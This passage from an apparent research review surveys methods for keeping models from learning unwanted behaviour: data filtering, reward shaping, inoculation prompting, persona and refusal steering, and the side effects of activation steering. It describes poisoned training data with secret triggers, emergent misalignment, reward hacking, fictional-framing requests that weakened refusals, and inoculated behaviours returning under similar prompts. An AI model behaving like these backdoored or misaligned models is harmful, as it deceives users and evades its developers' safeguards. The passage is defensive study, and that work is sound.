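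Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about one thirtieth of the filtered model's compute with document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth with token filtering. The effect grew with model size. After token filtering, the models answered multiple-choice questions about medicine at around chance level, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. But models this small don't do very well on such tests to begin with, so a modest loss in those subjects could be hard to see.

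Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical content filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Earlier studies found the opposite for toxic language, where models that had seen less of it were harder to train to respond to it properly. The results may differ because toxicity is a manner of speaking that can appear in any conversation, while medicine is a subject with its own vocabulary.

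In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also regularly inserted training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

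All these methods require the developer to choose the subject before pretraining, and a mistake means starting again. They also take the knowledge away from legitimate users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that confines the knowledge to a small group of weights during training. The developer can then delete those weights from the public version and keep them in a version for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for companies that don't release their weights. Everyone would get a filtered model, and the trusted users' version would be connected to a database of the missing material.

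## Can a model learn from flawed data without picking up the unwanted behaviour?

A developer can often keep flawed examples in the training data and still prevent a model from learning the behaviour they contain. Developers usually keep such examples because they also teach something useful, which filtering would remove. They account for the unwanted behaviour separately during training, for example by asking for it in the prompt (inoculation prompting) or by subtracting its share of the reward, so that training teaches the model less of it. Researchers have used this approach to suppress traits they had deliberately planted and to restore refusals that ordinary preference training had weakened. It works less well for habits that appear only in narrow contexts, and inoculation prompting, the simplest of these methods, can leave behaviour that particular prompts still trigger.

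### How one reward teaches several things

*Anatomy of Post-Training*, by Usha Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, explains several of these methods with one formula. Reinforcement learning and preference training usually try to increase the reward while a KL penalty, with weight β, keeps the model close to its starting point. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, and let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives this answer. The best solution to the training problem is then

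π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The smaller β is, the more the reward can change the model.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give two equally good answers, one of which mentions a goblin, and the grader gives that answer one extra point. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the goblin answer by e ≈ 2.72, so its probability rises from 50% to 2.72/3.72 ≈ 73%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 88%. If the developer subtracts the extra point from the reward, the two answers earn the same reward and the probability returns to 50%.

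A real grader responds to many properties at once, such as accuracy, politeness and formatting, but gives only one overall score. Bhalla and colleagues treat this score as a sum of separate scores, one for each property, or concept. If the concepts are independent, a developer can cancel one concept's score without changing what the model learns about the others. The researchers call this "explaining away" the concept.

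Side effects arise when the concepts aren't independent. Suppose one answer gets one more point of reward than another because it is clearer, but the developer's detector for an unwanted style also gives it half a point for clarity. Subtracting the detector's score halves the reward for clarity. After training, the clearer answer has a probability of 62% instead of 73%, so the model has become slightly worse at something the developer wanted.

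### Subtracting the unwanted part

Reward shaping applies the formula directly. The developer chooses a detector for the unwanted concept u, such as an SAE feature, a probe or a steering vector. The detector gives each answer a score s_u(x, y), and the corrected reward is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s_u(x, y),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In the goblin example, λ = 1 cancels the goblin's advantage. With λ = 2, the goblin costs a point, and its probability falls to 27%, below where it started. A negative λ would encourage goblins. Filtering can only withhold a lesson, whereas reward shaping can also teach the opposite one.

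Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward to correct, so the correction goes into the loss. For each pair of answers, let Δ be the amount by which training has so far raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Let S be the preferred answer's detector score minus the rejected answer's. The loss is

−log σ(βΔ + λS), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

At the start of training, Δ is zero, so without the correction each pair pushes the model with a strength of σ(0) = 0.5. If the preferred answer contains much more of the unwanted trait, so that λS = 2, the strength falls to σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. The pair stays in the data but affects the model about a quarter as much. If the rejected answer contains much more of the trait, so that λS = −2, the strength rises to σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

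### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting needs no detector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) prefix the training examples with a short system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait. They leave the answers unchanged, fine-tune as usual, and drop the system prompt when they use the model.

In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals in general conversation. When every training example included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. With a prompt about capitals instead, it often answered in Spanish but without capitals. When they trained the model on a mixture of Spanish and French answers and included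 a request for Spanish only in the Spanish examples, it learned to answer in French.

The formula suggests why. Suppose the original model shows a quirk in 50% of its answers, and the training answers contain it 73% of the time. If the added prompt already raises the model's rate to 73%, training doesn't raise it further, and the rate without the prompt stays at 50%. If the prompt raises the rate only to 60%, training raises it the rest of the way to 73%, and the rate without the prompt rises to about 64%. This calculation assumes that what the model learns applies equally with and without the prompt, and later experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

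A good inoculation prompt should therefore make the original model show the behaviour strongly. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, try several prompts on the model before training and choose the one that best elicits the behaviour. For example, to stop a model learning to write code that merely passes a given test, they insert an instruction to write code that works only on that test.

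Tan and colleagues also found that the meaning of the prompt matters. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. A prompt that described a habit of writing subtly faulty code reduced the misalignment, but a placebo prompt with similar wording and no mention of the faults did not. Small changes in wording also mattered, and prompts that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only being evil.

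A single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, another contained examples of cheating on tasks, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, including writing insecure code. This works for a developer who wants the narrow behaviour without the broader misalignment, but a developer who wants secure code needs a different prompt or different data.

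Tan and colleagues report that inoculated models were not significantly worse than ordinarily fine-tuned ones on tests of instruction following and alignment. This shows that the prompt added no large damage, though the fine-tuning may still have done some. In one case, inoculating GPT-4.1 against writing in Spanish also weakened its learning of a wanted trait, writing in capital letters, for reasons they couldn't identify. This didn't happen in Qwen2.5-7B.

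The method can also help when a developer suspects sabotage but doesn't know how it was done. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a secret trigger in the user's message, with 6,000 examples of secure code. Ordinary training produced a model that was misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. An inoculation prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when "an unusual token" is present largely prevented this, even though it didn't name the trigger or identify the poisoned examples. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

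### Supplying or blocking the concept inside the model

Preventative steering has the same aim as inoculation prompting, but it acts on the activations. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) begins with a trait such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. A language model writes suitable questions and pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. The difference between its average activations in the two cases is the persona vector v.

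During fine-tuning, the researchers add this vector to the activations at every step,

h′ = h + αv,

and they stop adding it once training is over. It may seem strange to push a model towards evil in order to keep it from becoming evil. But the vector already supplies what the flawed examples call for, so training has less reason to change the weights in that direction.

Chen and colleagues compared preventative steering with fine-tuning normally and then subtracting the vector whenever the model is used. Both methods reduced the traits. Subtracting the vector afterwards lowered accuracy on MMLU as the steering became stronger, while steering during training preserved accuracy better. One likely reason is that steering a finished model alters its activations in every answer, even when the trait is irrelevant. But preventative steering at a single layer didn't always prevent a trait when the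 data had been designed to teach it.

Concept ablation fine-tuning blocks a concept during training instead of supplying it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), who proposed the method, look for directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts, using sparse autoencoders or a simpler statistical decomposition, and inspect text to interpret them. While the model trains, they remove the component of the activations along each chosen direction v̂, a vector of length 1:

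h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂.

The model must learn the task without those directions, which the researchers restore after training. When the training data was insecure code, this method cut misaligned answers tenfold without reducing performance on the training task. A similar experiment by Nadaf eliminated broad misalignment, but it also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The outcome therefore seems to depend on whether the chosen directions represent only the unwanted behaviour.

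The two methods overlap more than their descriptions suggest. If a well-behaved model's activations normally point away from the evil direction, ablation sets their component along it to zero and so moves them towards evil, like weak preventative steering. If the activations have almost no component along that direction, ablation changes little at the start of training and mainly prevents the model from using the direction later.

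### A comparison on planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues compared reward shaping, inoculation prompting, preventative steering and token filtering on five unwanted traits that they had added to the training data: forced cheerfulness, excessive formality, overconfidence, avoiding a position on contested questions, and working the word "goblin" into explanations. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the data AllenAI had assembled for training OLMo 3. For each trait, they had a language model rewrite about 5% of the fine-tuning answers (87,000) to show the trait. They also replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with 13,680 new ones in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected answer didn't.

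After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, in unrelated contexts, according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own account of the research. The researchers then repeated the preference training with each of the four methods. The inoculation prompt for this trait asked the model to use the word "goblin" three to six times per answer as a metaphor for problems.

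All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits, by amounts that varied with the trait and the method. Token filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as formality, which are spread over a whole answer. It suited the goblin trait better because that trait appears mostly in a single word.

This was an easier problem than most developers face, because the researchers knew the trait in advance and computed its direction from answers written to display it. The direction identified the trait almost perfectly in new text, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.96 and 1. A developer investigating an unexplained user complaint would first have to find the trait behind it.

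A direction that detects a trait almost perfectly can still be poor at steering the model. The direction for avoiding a position had an F1 score of 0.97 for detection, but steering along it at the best strength produced an average trait score of only 0.18 out of 2, compared with 1.60 for overconfidence. When a direction detects a trait well but steers poorly, a developer has reason to prefer reward shaping, which needs only the detection.

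One printed example from a related experiment also suggests that correcting excessive hedging might stop a model from expressing doubt where doubt is appropriate. A user asked about a case in which somebody had falsified the testimony of more than 200 doctors to make marijuana illegal. The model trained to hedge gave a vague, heavily qualified answer. After reward shaping, it named the case as "United States v. Dudley and Stephens". Dudley and Stephens were English sailors tried in 1884 for killing and eating a cabin boy. One example can't show that the correction caused the mistake, since the model might have invented a case without any of this training, but developers who penalise hedging should check for this side effect.

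### Finding what a preference dataset will teach

Bhalla and colleagues also looked for faults that nobody had planted. They ran a sparse autoencoder over about 260,000 preference pairs from the OLMo 3 data and compared the features active in the preferred and rejected answers. If a group of features is more active in the preferred answers, training should make the corresponding concept more common in the model's answers.

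They grouped features that tend to be active together. Separately, they grouped the pairs by the concepts in their answers, ignoring which answer was preferred, since otherwise the groups would have contained the result they were testing for. Within each group of pairs, they measured how strongly the preferred answers leaned towards a concept and compared this with the rest of the data. They kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the dataset.

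To check the predictions, the researchers trained the model and measured how its features had changed. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation among feature groups (R² = 0.9), but only 58% when predicting changes for particular kinds of prompts. Many of these prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, so training on them changed the model little.

Goodfire presents the first result as evidence that developers can predict which behaviours training will amplify or suppress. The result is impressive, but the prompts used for the check came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar requests. The result also concerns groups of features, and someone still has to work out which behaviour a group represents and whether it is harmful. Goodfire argues that this approach is better than having a language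 model read the data, because that model has to guess what the trained model will learn, but its post gives no figures for the comparison.

The search did find behaviours that few people would have thought to test for. One group of pairs was about fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish with the smell. The preferred answers described the scene in detail, and the rejected ones politely declined. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. From other groups, the model learned to praise users for meaningless physics theories, to supply links on sensitive topics and to recognise which benchmarks test questions came from.

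Goodfire is building these techniques into Silico, a commercial platform for developing models, so it has a financial interest in the results. However, its post describes several cases in which the repairs fell short.

### Repairing weakened safeguards

Most seriously, preference training made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Many of the preference pairs that caused this put the request in a fictional setting. In one, the user described a world without ethics and told the model to play a rogue AI that finds a drug dealer. The preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

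Bhalla and colleagues tried to repair this in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models had refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Going back to that checkpoint would therefore have restored the over-refusal and lost the gains in general ability. A good repair had to increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

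Reward shaping was the only method that did this with reasonable consistency across the four models. It also kept much of the general ability gained from preference training. By changing λ, the researchers could trade refusals of harmful requests against scores on AllenAI's OLMES benchmarks. A large λ could strengthen refusals beyond what the model would learn from the data, whereas filtering could only stop the flawed pairs from weakening them.

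Inoculation prompting did not improve results consistently, and often did not improve them at all, so the researchers left it out of the reported results. It may have helped so little because a model trained to refuse still tends to refuse when a system prompt tells it to comply. The prompt would then account for little of the compliance in the training data, and the model would still learn most of that compliance.

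Preventative steering needed a second attempt. In the first, the researchers added a refusal vector while the model processed the preferred answers. Adding the same vector to the finished model then caused fewer refusals than it did in models trained by other methods. A newly computed refusal vector also had a weaker effect, though the reduction was smaller. Training had apparently counteracted the intervention by changing how the model represented refusal. Ordinary tests could miss this side effect, which matters to developers who use the refusal vector to monitor or steer the finished model.

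The second version applied steering to the rejected answers, which in the flawed pairs were often refusals. This worked better and left the refusal direction more usable. Bhalla and colleagues suggest reward shaping avoids the problem because it doesn't force the correction through one layer.

The repaired model still needs to be tested on harmless requests for fiction. In Goodfire's example, a user says they are researching a thriller and asks for a description of how a character illegally made a pistol fully automatic. The model refused before preference training, complied after ordinary preference training, and refused again after the repair. That is the intended result, but if the model has learned to associate fictional settings with harmful requests, it might also refuse an ordinary crime novelist. The researchers measured over-refusal with XSTest, whose short questions are a poor test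 of how a model responds to long creative requests.

### Habits that the methods could not isolate

The methods did less well on the faults tied to particular kinds of prompts. Bhalla and colleagues chose the best available method for each of four faults in Llama-3.1-8B. Each fault became less common on average, but only one of the reductions was statistically significant.

| Habit after preference training | How they measured it | Result of the best repair |
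|---|---|---|
| Flattery in response to physics theories | Rating by a language model | Reduction not significant |
| Questionable fan fiction | Rating by a language model | Reduction not significant |
| Recognising the benchmark a question came from | Share of questions identified | Reduction not significant |
| Invented links on sensitive topics | Number of links | Significant but partial reduction |

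The links looked useful at first, but the researchers checked them by hand and found that almost all were invented. Goodfire concludes that the model had learned what helpfulness looks like to a rater. Goodfire expects that a full fix will require either rewriting the data or using a reward designed specifically to discourage invented facts.

The flattery about physics was hard to separate from the model's general manner because the preference data contained few other clear examples of sycophancy. The same shortage had limited the attempt to control sycophancy in general. The fan fiction persisted even after the researchers filtered out examples by searching for telltale patterns. They then found many more similar stories in the earlier fine-tuning data, so the model had probably learned the habit before the stage they were correcting.

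The side effects of imperfect separation were clearer with formatting. The researchers tried to reduce one element at a time (bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules or long dashes), each of which a simple text search could count. Reward shaping and token filtering performed best overall, usually with little loss of general ability. But reducing one element generally reduced the others too. A detector meant for bold type often picked up decorated text in general.

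SAE features affected the other elements less, but they also removed less of the formatting overall. The researchers think this is because an autoencoder splits a concept into narrow pieces, such as bold type in web text and bold type in mathematical documents, so a correction based on one piece doesn't affect the others. A developer who wants fewer tables and no other change would accept the weaker effect, while one who wants plainer answers in general might prefer the broader detector.

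Encouraging a trait can also reduce a model's general performance. When Bhalla and colleagues used reward shaping to make a model more playful, playfulness rose steadily with the strength of the correction, while performance on the general benchmarks fell roughly linearly. A developer therefore has to decide how much performance to give up for more playfulness.

### When an inoculated behaviour comes back

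Inoculation prompting can succeed on standard tests and still leave the unwanted behaviour easy to trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without a system prompt, the trained model seemed well behaved. With innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", it gave some misaligned answers, while the original model and a model trained on secure code did not. Across all the system prompts they tried, including the inoculation prompt itself, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%.

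A second experiment had more extreme results. The researchers used an existing dataset with about 3,000 harmless examples and 90 in which a question with an unusual formatting instruction had an answer that matched facts about Hitler's life. A model trained normally on this data claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name with the same formatting instruction. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most of the ten training runs but clearly failed in one. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate in the successful runs rose to almost 100%, far higher than after normal training.

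Other prompts also triggered the persona, including the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some runs never answered in the persona and others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might, worked much better, and the persona returned only under very similar prompts. So a developer can't assume that success with one training run or prompt will be repeated with another.

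*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness when the training prompts contained an invented "quarantine" token. System prompts with related cues but without the token, such as a statement that the assistant was in quarantine mode, all increased misalignment. Negating the training prompt or replacing the token with an English synonym often triggered the behaviour too. The effect varied widely between training runs.

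These results contradict the assumption that the model learns the same thing with and without the prompt. A model can also reduce its training error by learning a rule that applies only when something like the training prompt is present. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché and Warncke (2026) go further and argue that a fixed training prompt can make any trait conditional on it, including traits the prompt doesn't mention. Part of the apparent success would then come from testing the model under a different prompt from the one used in training. A wanted skill could weaken for the same reason, which might explain why GPT-4.1 learned less about capitals.

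This can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiments by Tan and colleagues the placebo prompt was also present only during training and didn't reduce emergent misalignment. The content of an inoculation prompt therefore matters too. But it may not be possible to get the benefit of that content without the side effect. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani (2026) on a model with one billion parameters, in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment also triggered it most strongly when he used them again.

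### Replies and attempted repairs

The strongest evidence for inoculation prompting comes from Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used the method in a realistic reinforcement learning setting where models learned to cheat on their tasks. It reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it in training Claude. The tests didn't include the inoculation prompt, so these figures don't measure how easily that prompt would bring the behaviour back.

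Several differences might explain why Anthropic's results were better. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, under the same prompt used in training. Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing before answering. And cheating on a task may be less closely associated with general malice than the behaviour in the other experiments. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the prompt to finished answers and used supervised fine-tuning, misalignment appeared, especially in tasks where the model acts with some independence.

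Dubiński and colleagues tested the first two differences with fine-tuning data that contained deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. They measured misalignment on unrelated questions with the inoculation prompt present, which is the most severe test.

| Model | Answers used for training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
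| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written with reasoning, which was then deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written with reasoning, which was kept | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers halved the rate of misalignment under the inoculation prompt and eliminated it under two other prompts, one harmless and one with the opposite meaning. Similar training didn't help Qwen3-32B. The reasoning results are encouraging, but most of the improvement also appeared when the researchers deleted the reasoning text. They suggest that the format of those answers, which kept the empty reasoning markers, may have had some effect of its own. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much conditional behaviour remains in a model trained like Claude.

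Researchers have also tried varying the inoculation prompt. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of how several of these defences work, draws the prompt for each training example at random from a small set, so the model doesn't see the same wording every time. Varying the wording may not be enough, however. The security-course version of the insecure code data also used varied wording, and GPT-4.1 still became misaligned when a test prompt resembled it.

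*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the inoculation prompt, which asks for the unwanted trait, only in examples that contain the trait. The clean examples get other system prompts, in roughly equal shares: neutral ones, unrelated statements, sentences with the opposite meaning, and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. The model thus sees good answers paired with many prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, which should teach it to show the trait only when given that exact request. This requires the developer to know which examples are clean. When a fault is spread thinly through hundreds of thousands of examples, the flawed ones are hard to find, which is also what makes filtering difficult.

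*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the inoculation prompt with an adapter, so there is no training prompt for a later prompt to resemble. It tests this with three kinds of system prompt that don't ask for the bad behaviour: irrelevant prompts, negations of the inoculation prompt, and harmless sentences that share its key words, such as a remark that good and evil are complex concepts. In one setting, the harmless sentences slightly increased the unwanted trait, but the increase also appeared in the model without any fine-tuning, so the adapter hadn't caused it. A variant with a gate on the adapter kept more of the wanted traits but protected less against unexpected triggers.

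## What does steering a model's activations cost?

Activation steering needs no retraining, and a developer can adjust it or switch it off at any time. But unlike preventative steering, it changes every answer the finished model gives. The answers usually become less relevant, fluent or accurate, and stronger steering makes them worse. In a 2026 comparison of 23 methods, any form of activation steering that produced more of the target behaviour than a well-written prompt also did more damage elsewhere.

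### How a steering vector works

The standard method starts with pairs of texts that differ in the target behaviour. For sycophancy, a researcher might take a set of questions and give each one two answers, one that flatters the user and one that doesn't. The model processes both versions, and the researcher records its activations at one layer. The steering vector is the average difference,

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻),

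where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the flattering and the plain version of pair i, and N is the number of pairs. Subtracting within pairs cancels most of what the two versions share, such as the topic, but any other consistent difference, such as length, stays in the vector.

While the model writes, the developer adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at that layer:

h′ = h + αv.

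A positive α increases the behaviour and a negative α reduces it. The same α can be weak in one model and overwhelming in another, because activations differ in size between layers and models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the activations at that layer. A relative strength of 0.2 means the added vector is a fifth as long as the average activation.

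For small shifts, the change in the target behaviour is roughly proportional to the steering strength, α, and the damage, measured as the square of each unwanted change, is roughly proportional to α². Doubling the strength therefore roughly doubles the effect and quadruples the damage. This approximation fails when strong steering makes the text repetitive or incoherent, but damage still tends to increase with strength. Across the steered models that Raj tested, the increase in prediction error on ordinary text had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative strength.

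How well steering works also depends on the layer. Raj found that steering worked best between about 35% and 52% of the way through the layers in two Llama models and a Mistral model, but at 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5-7B. A developer therefore can't simply copy the settings from one model to another.

### Steering compared with a prompt

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, present SteerScope, a set of tests that measures eleven side effects of steering:

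- the relevance of an answer to the request, and its fluency
- knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), mathematics (MATH) and instruction following (IFEval)
- truthfulness (TruthfulQA)
- social bias, scored separately for questions that give enough information to answer and questions that don't
- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

Yang and colleagues tested two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task, taken from an earlier benchmark, AxBench, was to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts, each with 72 pairs of training answers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept on a scale from 0 to 2. To combine the side effects, they divided each loss by the range of its scale and averaged the eleven results. A combined score of 0.10 means the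 model lost an average of a tenth of each measure's scale.

The table shows some of the results for the smaller model. The first three columns of figures are for English requests, and the last is an average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All the scales run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in target | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
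| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned adapter (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR: learned steering at all layers, variable strength | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| RePS: learned steering, fixed strength | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| S-PSR: learned steering at one layer, variable strength | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

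The simple difference of means had a third of the prompt's effect and did more damage on every measure in the table. Methods that learn the vector by gradient descent generally did better than those that compute it directly, although some needed more training examples to reach their full effect. A-PSR had a larger effect than the prompt but also larger side effects, with a combined side-effect score of 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one.

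For most methods, the gain in the target was about the same in other languages as in English. Relevance fell more in other languages for 11 of the 13 methods that had a clear effect. A developer who tests steering only in English could therefore get the intended effect in other languages but underestimate the loss of relevance there.

The main finding is that no activation method had both a larger effect than the prompt and a lower combined side-effect score. A developer who needs a very strong effect might still choose A-PSR despite its side effects. The combined score depends on how much each side effect counts, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, the finding held in more than 99.8% of cases for both models. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it held in 89% of cases for the smaller model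 and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt.

The task probably favours prompts, because a model can easily follow a request to mention something. A prompt may not overcome a habit that persists despite instructions. The fine-tuned Qwen model, for example, still accepted a quarter of harmful requests when told to refuse them. Some loss of relevance also comes from the task itself. The model that wrote the training answers was told to include the concept even if the result wasn't fully coherent, and a method that learns from such answers may learn the incoherence too.

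The individual measures often ranked the methods differently. A method's tendency to cause over-refusal correlated weakly or even negatively with most of its other side effects. Weak steering with some vectors slightly raised the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. This suggests that the steered concept itself interacted with the ability being tested, since a general benefit of small disturbances would have appeared in both directions.

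### Choosing a strength within a budget

Raj's experiment shows how much steering is possible once a developer has set a limit on lost capability, and whether that limit holds on new questions. It covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and invented facts, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj tried to increase and to decrease each behaviour in each model, which makes 56 goals.

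For each goal, Raj first chose the layer by its effect on the target behaviour. Then he tested four strengths on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). A strength was acceptable at a budget of ε if, on every test,

L ≥ −ε,

where L is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. This is a non-inferiority test, with the budget as the tolerance. Raj chose the acceptable strength with the largest effect, or no steering if none was acceptable, and then repeated all the tests on new questions without changing anything.

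| Budget | Goals with an acceptable strength (of 56) | Effect and budget both confirmed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At a budget of 1 point, the effect on the target held up for 23 of the 24 goals, but the limit on lost accuracy held up for only nine. Part of the reason is that the tests are small. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, half of them for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy is unchanged on average, but the 95% interval extends about 1.1 points to either side of zero, which is more than the budget allows, so the model fails. Raj acknowledges that many failures at this budget may reflect uncertainty rather than damage.

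The budget protected only the abilities that Raj had included in it. With the settings chosen for a 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K word problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each setting was tested on only 64 problems, so just 14 of the 56 losses were statistically clear individually, but the average loss is much larger than the budget. One likely explanation is that the three protected tests only require the model to choose among given answers, while a word problem takes several steps. A developer who wants to protect reasoning should include a test that makes the model write out its reasoning.

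Steering's effect on the target behaviour could also change when the model wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. A blinded language model judge scored the free answers from 0 to 4. Steering for sycophancy worked as intended, with the average score falling from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when Raj steered against sycophancy, and rising to 2.77 when he steered towards it. Steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal. The score for invented facts rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering to reduce invented facts may have made them slightly worse. These averages miss some of the worst damage because they leave out 12 of the 288 sets of answers, in which the model failed to stop writing.

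Raj also checked that the vectors did more than disturb the model. He compared each one with random vectors of the same length, and with vectors built from the same examples after randomly swapping the labels in each pair. The most demanding control was a random vector scaled to change the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did, measured by KL divergence. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all three controls had almost no effect. These controls can also help diagnose side effects. If a random vector of the same length harms performance at mathematics just as much, better training pairs are unlikely to help, so the developer should look for a gentler way to steer.

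### Which other behaviours change

Capability benchmarks don't measure whether steering has made a model less cautious or more long-winded. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured such side effects with a cross-effect matrix. Each row is a behaviour they steered, each column is a behaviour they measured, and each entry is the effect of steering the row's behaviour on the column's behaviour.

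The researchers defined 67 behaviours, from concise writing to detecting harmful intent, and built difference-of-means vectors for them in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Only 47 to 52 of the vectors in each model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, and these became the rows of a matrix. The researchers steered at five strengths within the range where the text stayed sound, and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. The prompts included coding problems, angry complaints and borderline requests, so that every behaviour had a chance to appear. Another language model rated each answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. For each pair of steered and rated behaviours, the researchers fitted a line of rating against strength and entered its slope in the matrix.

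Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was a change of 0.20 to 0.25 points across the whole range of strengths, equivalent to one answer in four or five moving by a full point. The strongest exceeded a full point on average in Gemma-3-4B. Random vectors changed the ratings by about 0.007 points. The number of side effects varied a lot between behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

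A single axis accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. At one end the model explains more, offers more help and takes more initiative, and at the other it is terse. Many vectors therefore shift the model along this axis whatever their intended purpose. A developer can easily test for this by checking whether the steered answers are longer or more elaborate. This test will miss some side effects, because about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed this axis.

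The effects between two behaviours often depended on which one was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering for disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs where both were significant.

The matrix depends heavily on the language model that did the rating. A second model's ratings closely matched the first's (rank correlation 0.93). But when people rated answers without knowing how the researchers had produced them, their ratings reproduced the model's ordering for only four of fifteen headline behaviours. The finding that steering has many side effects probably holds, because random vectors had little effect. Individual entries, such as a loss of empathy, need checking by human readers before anyone relies on them.

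### Predicting side effects before steering

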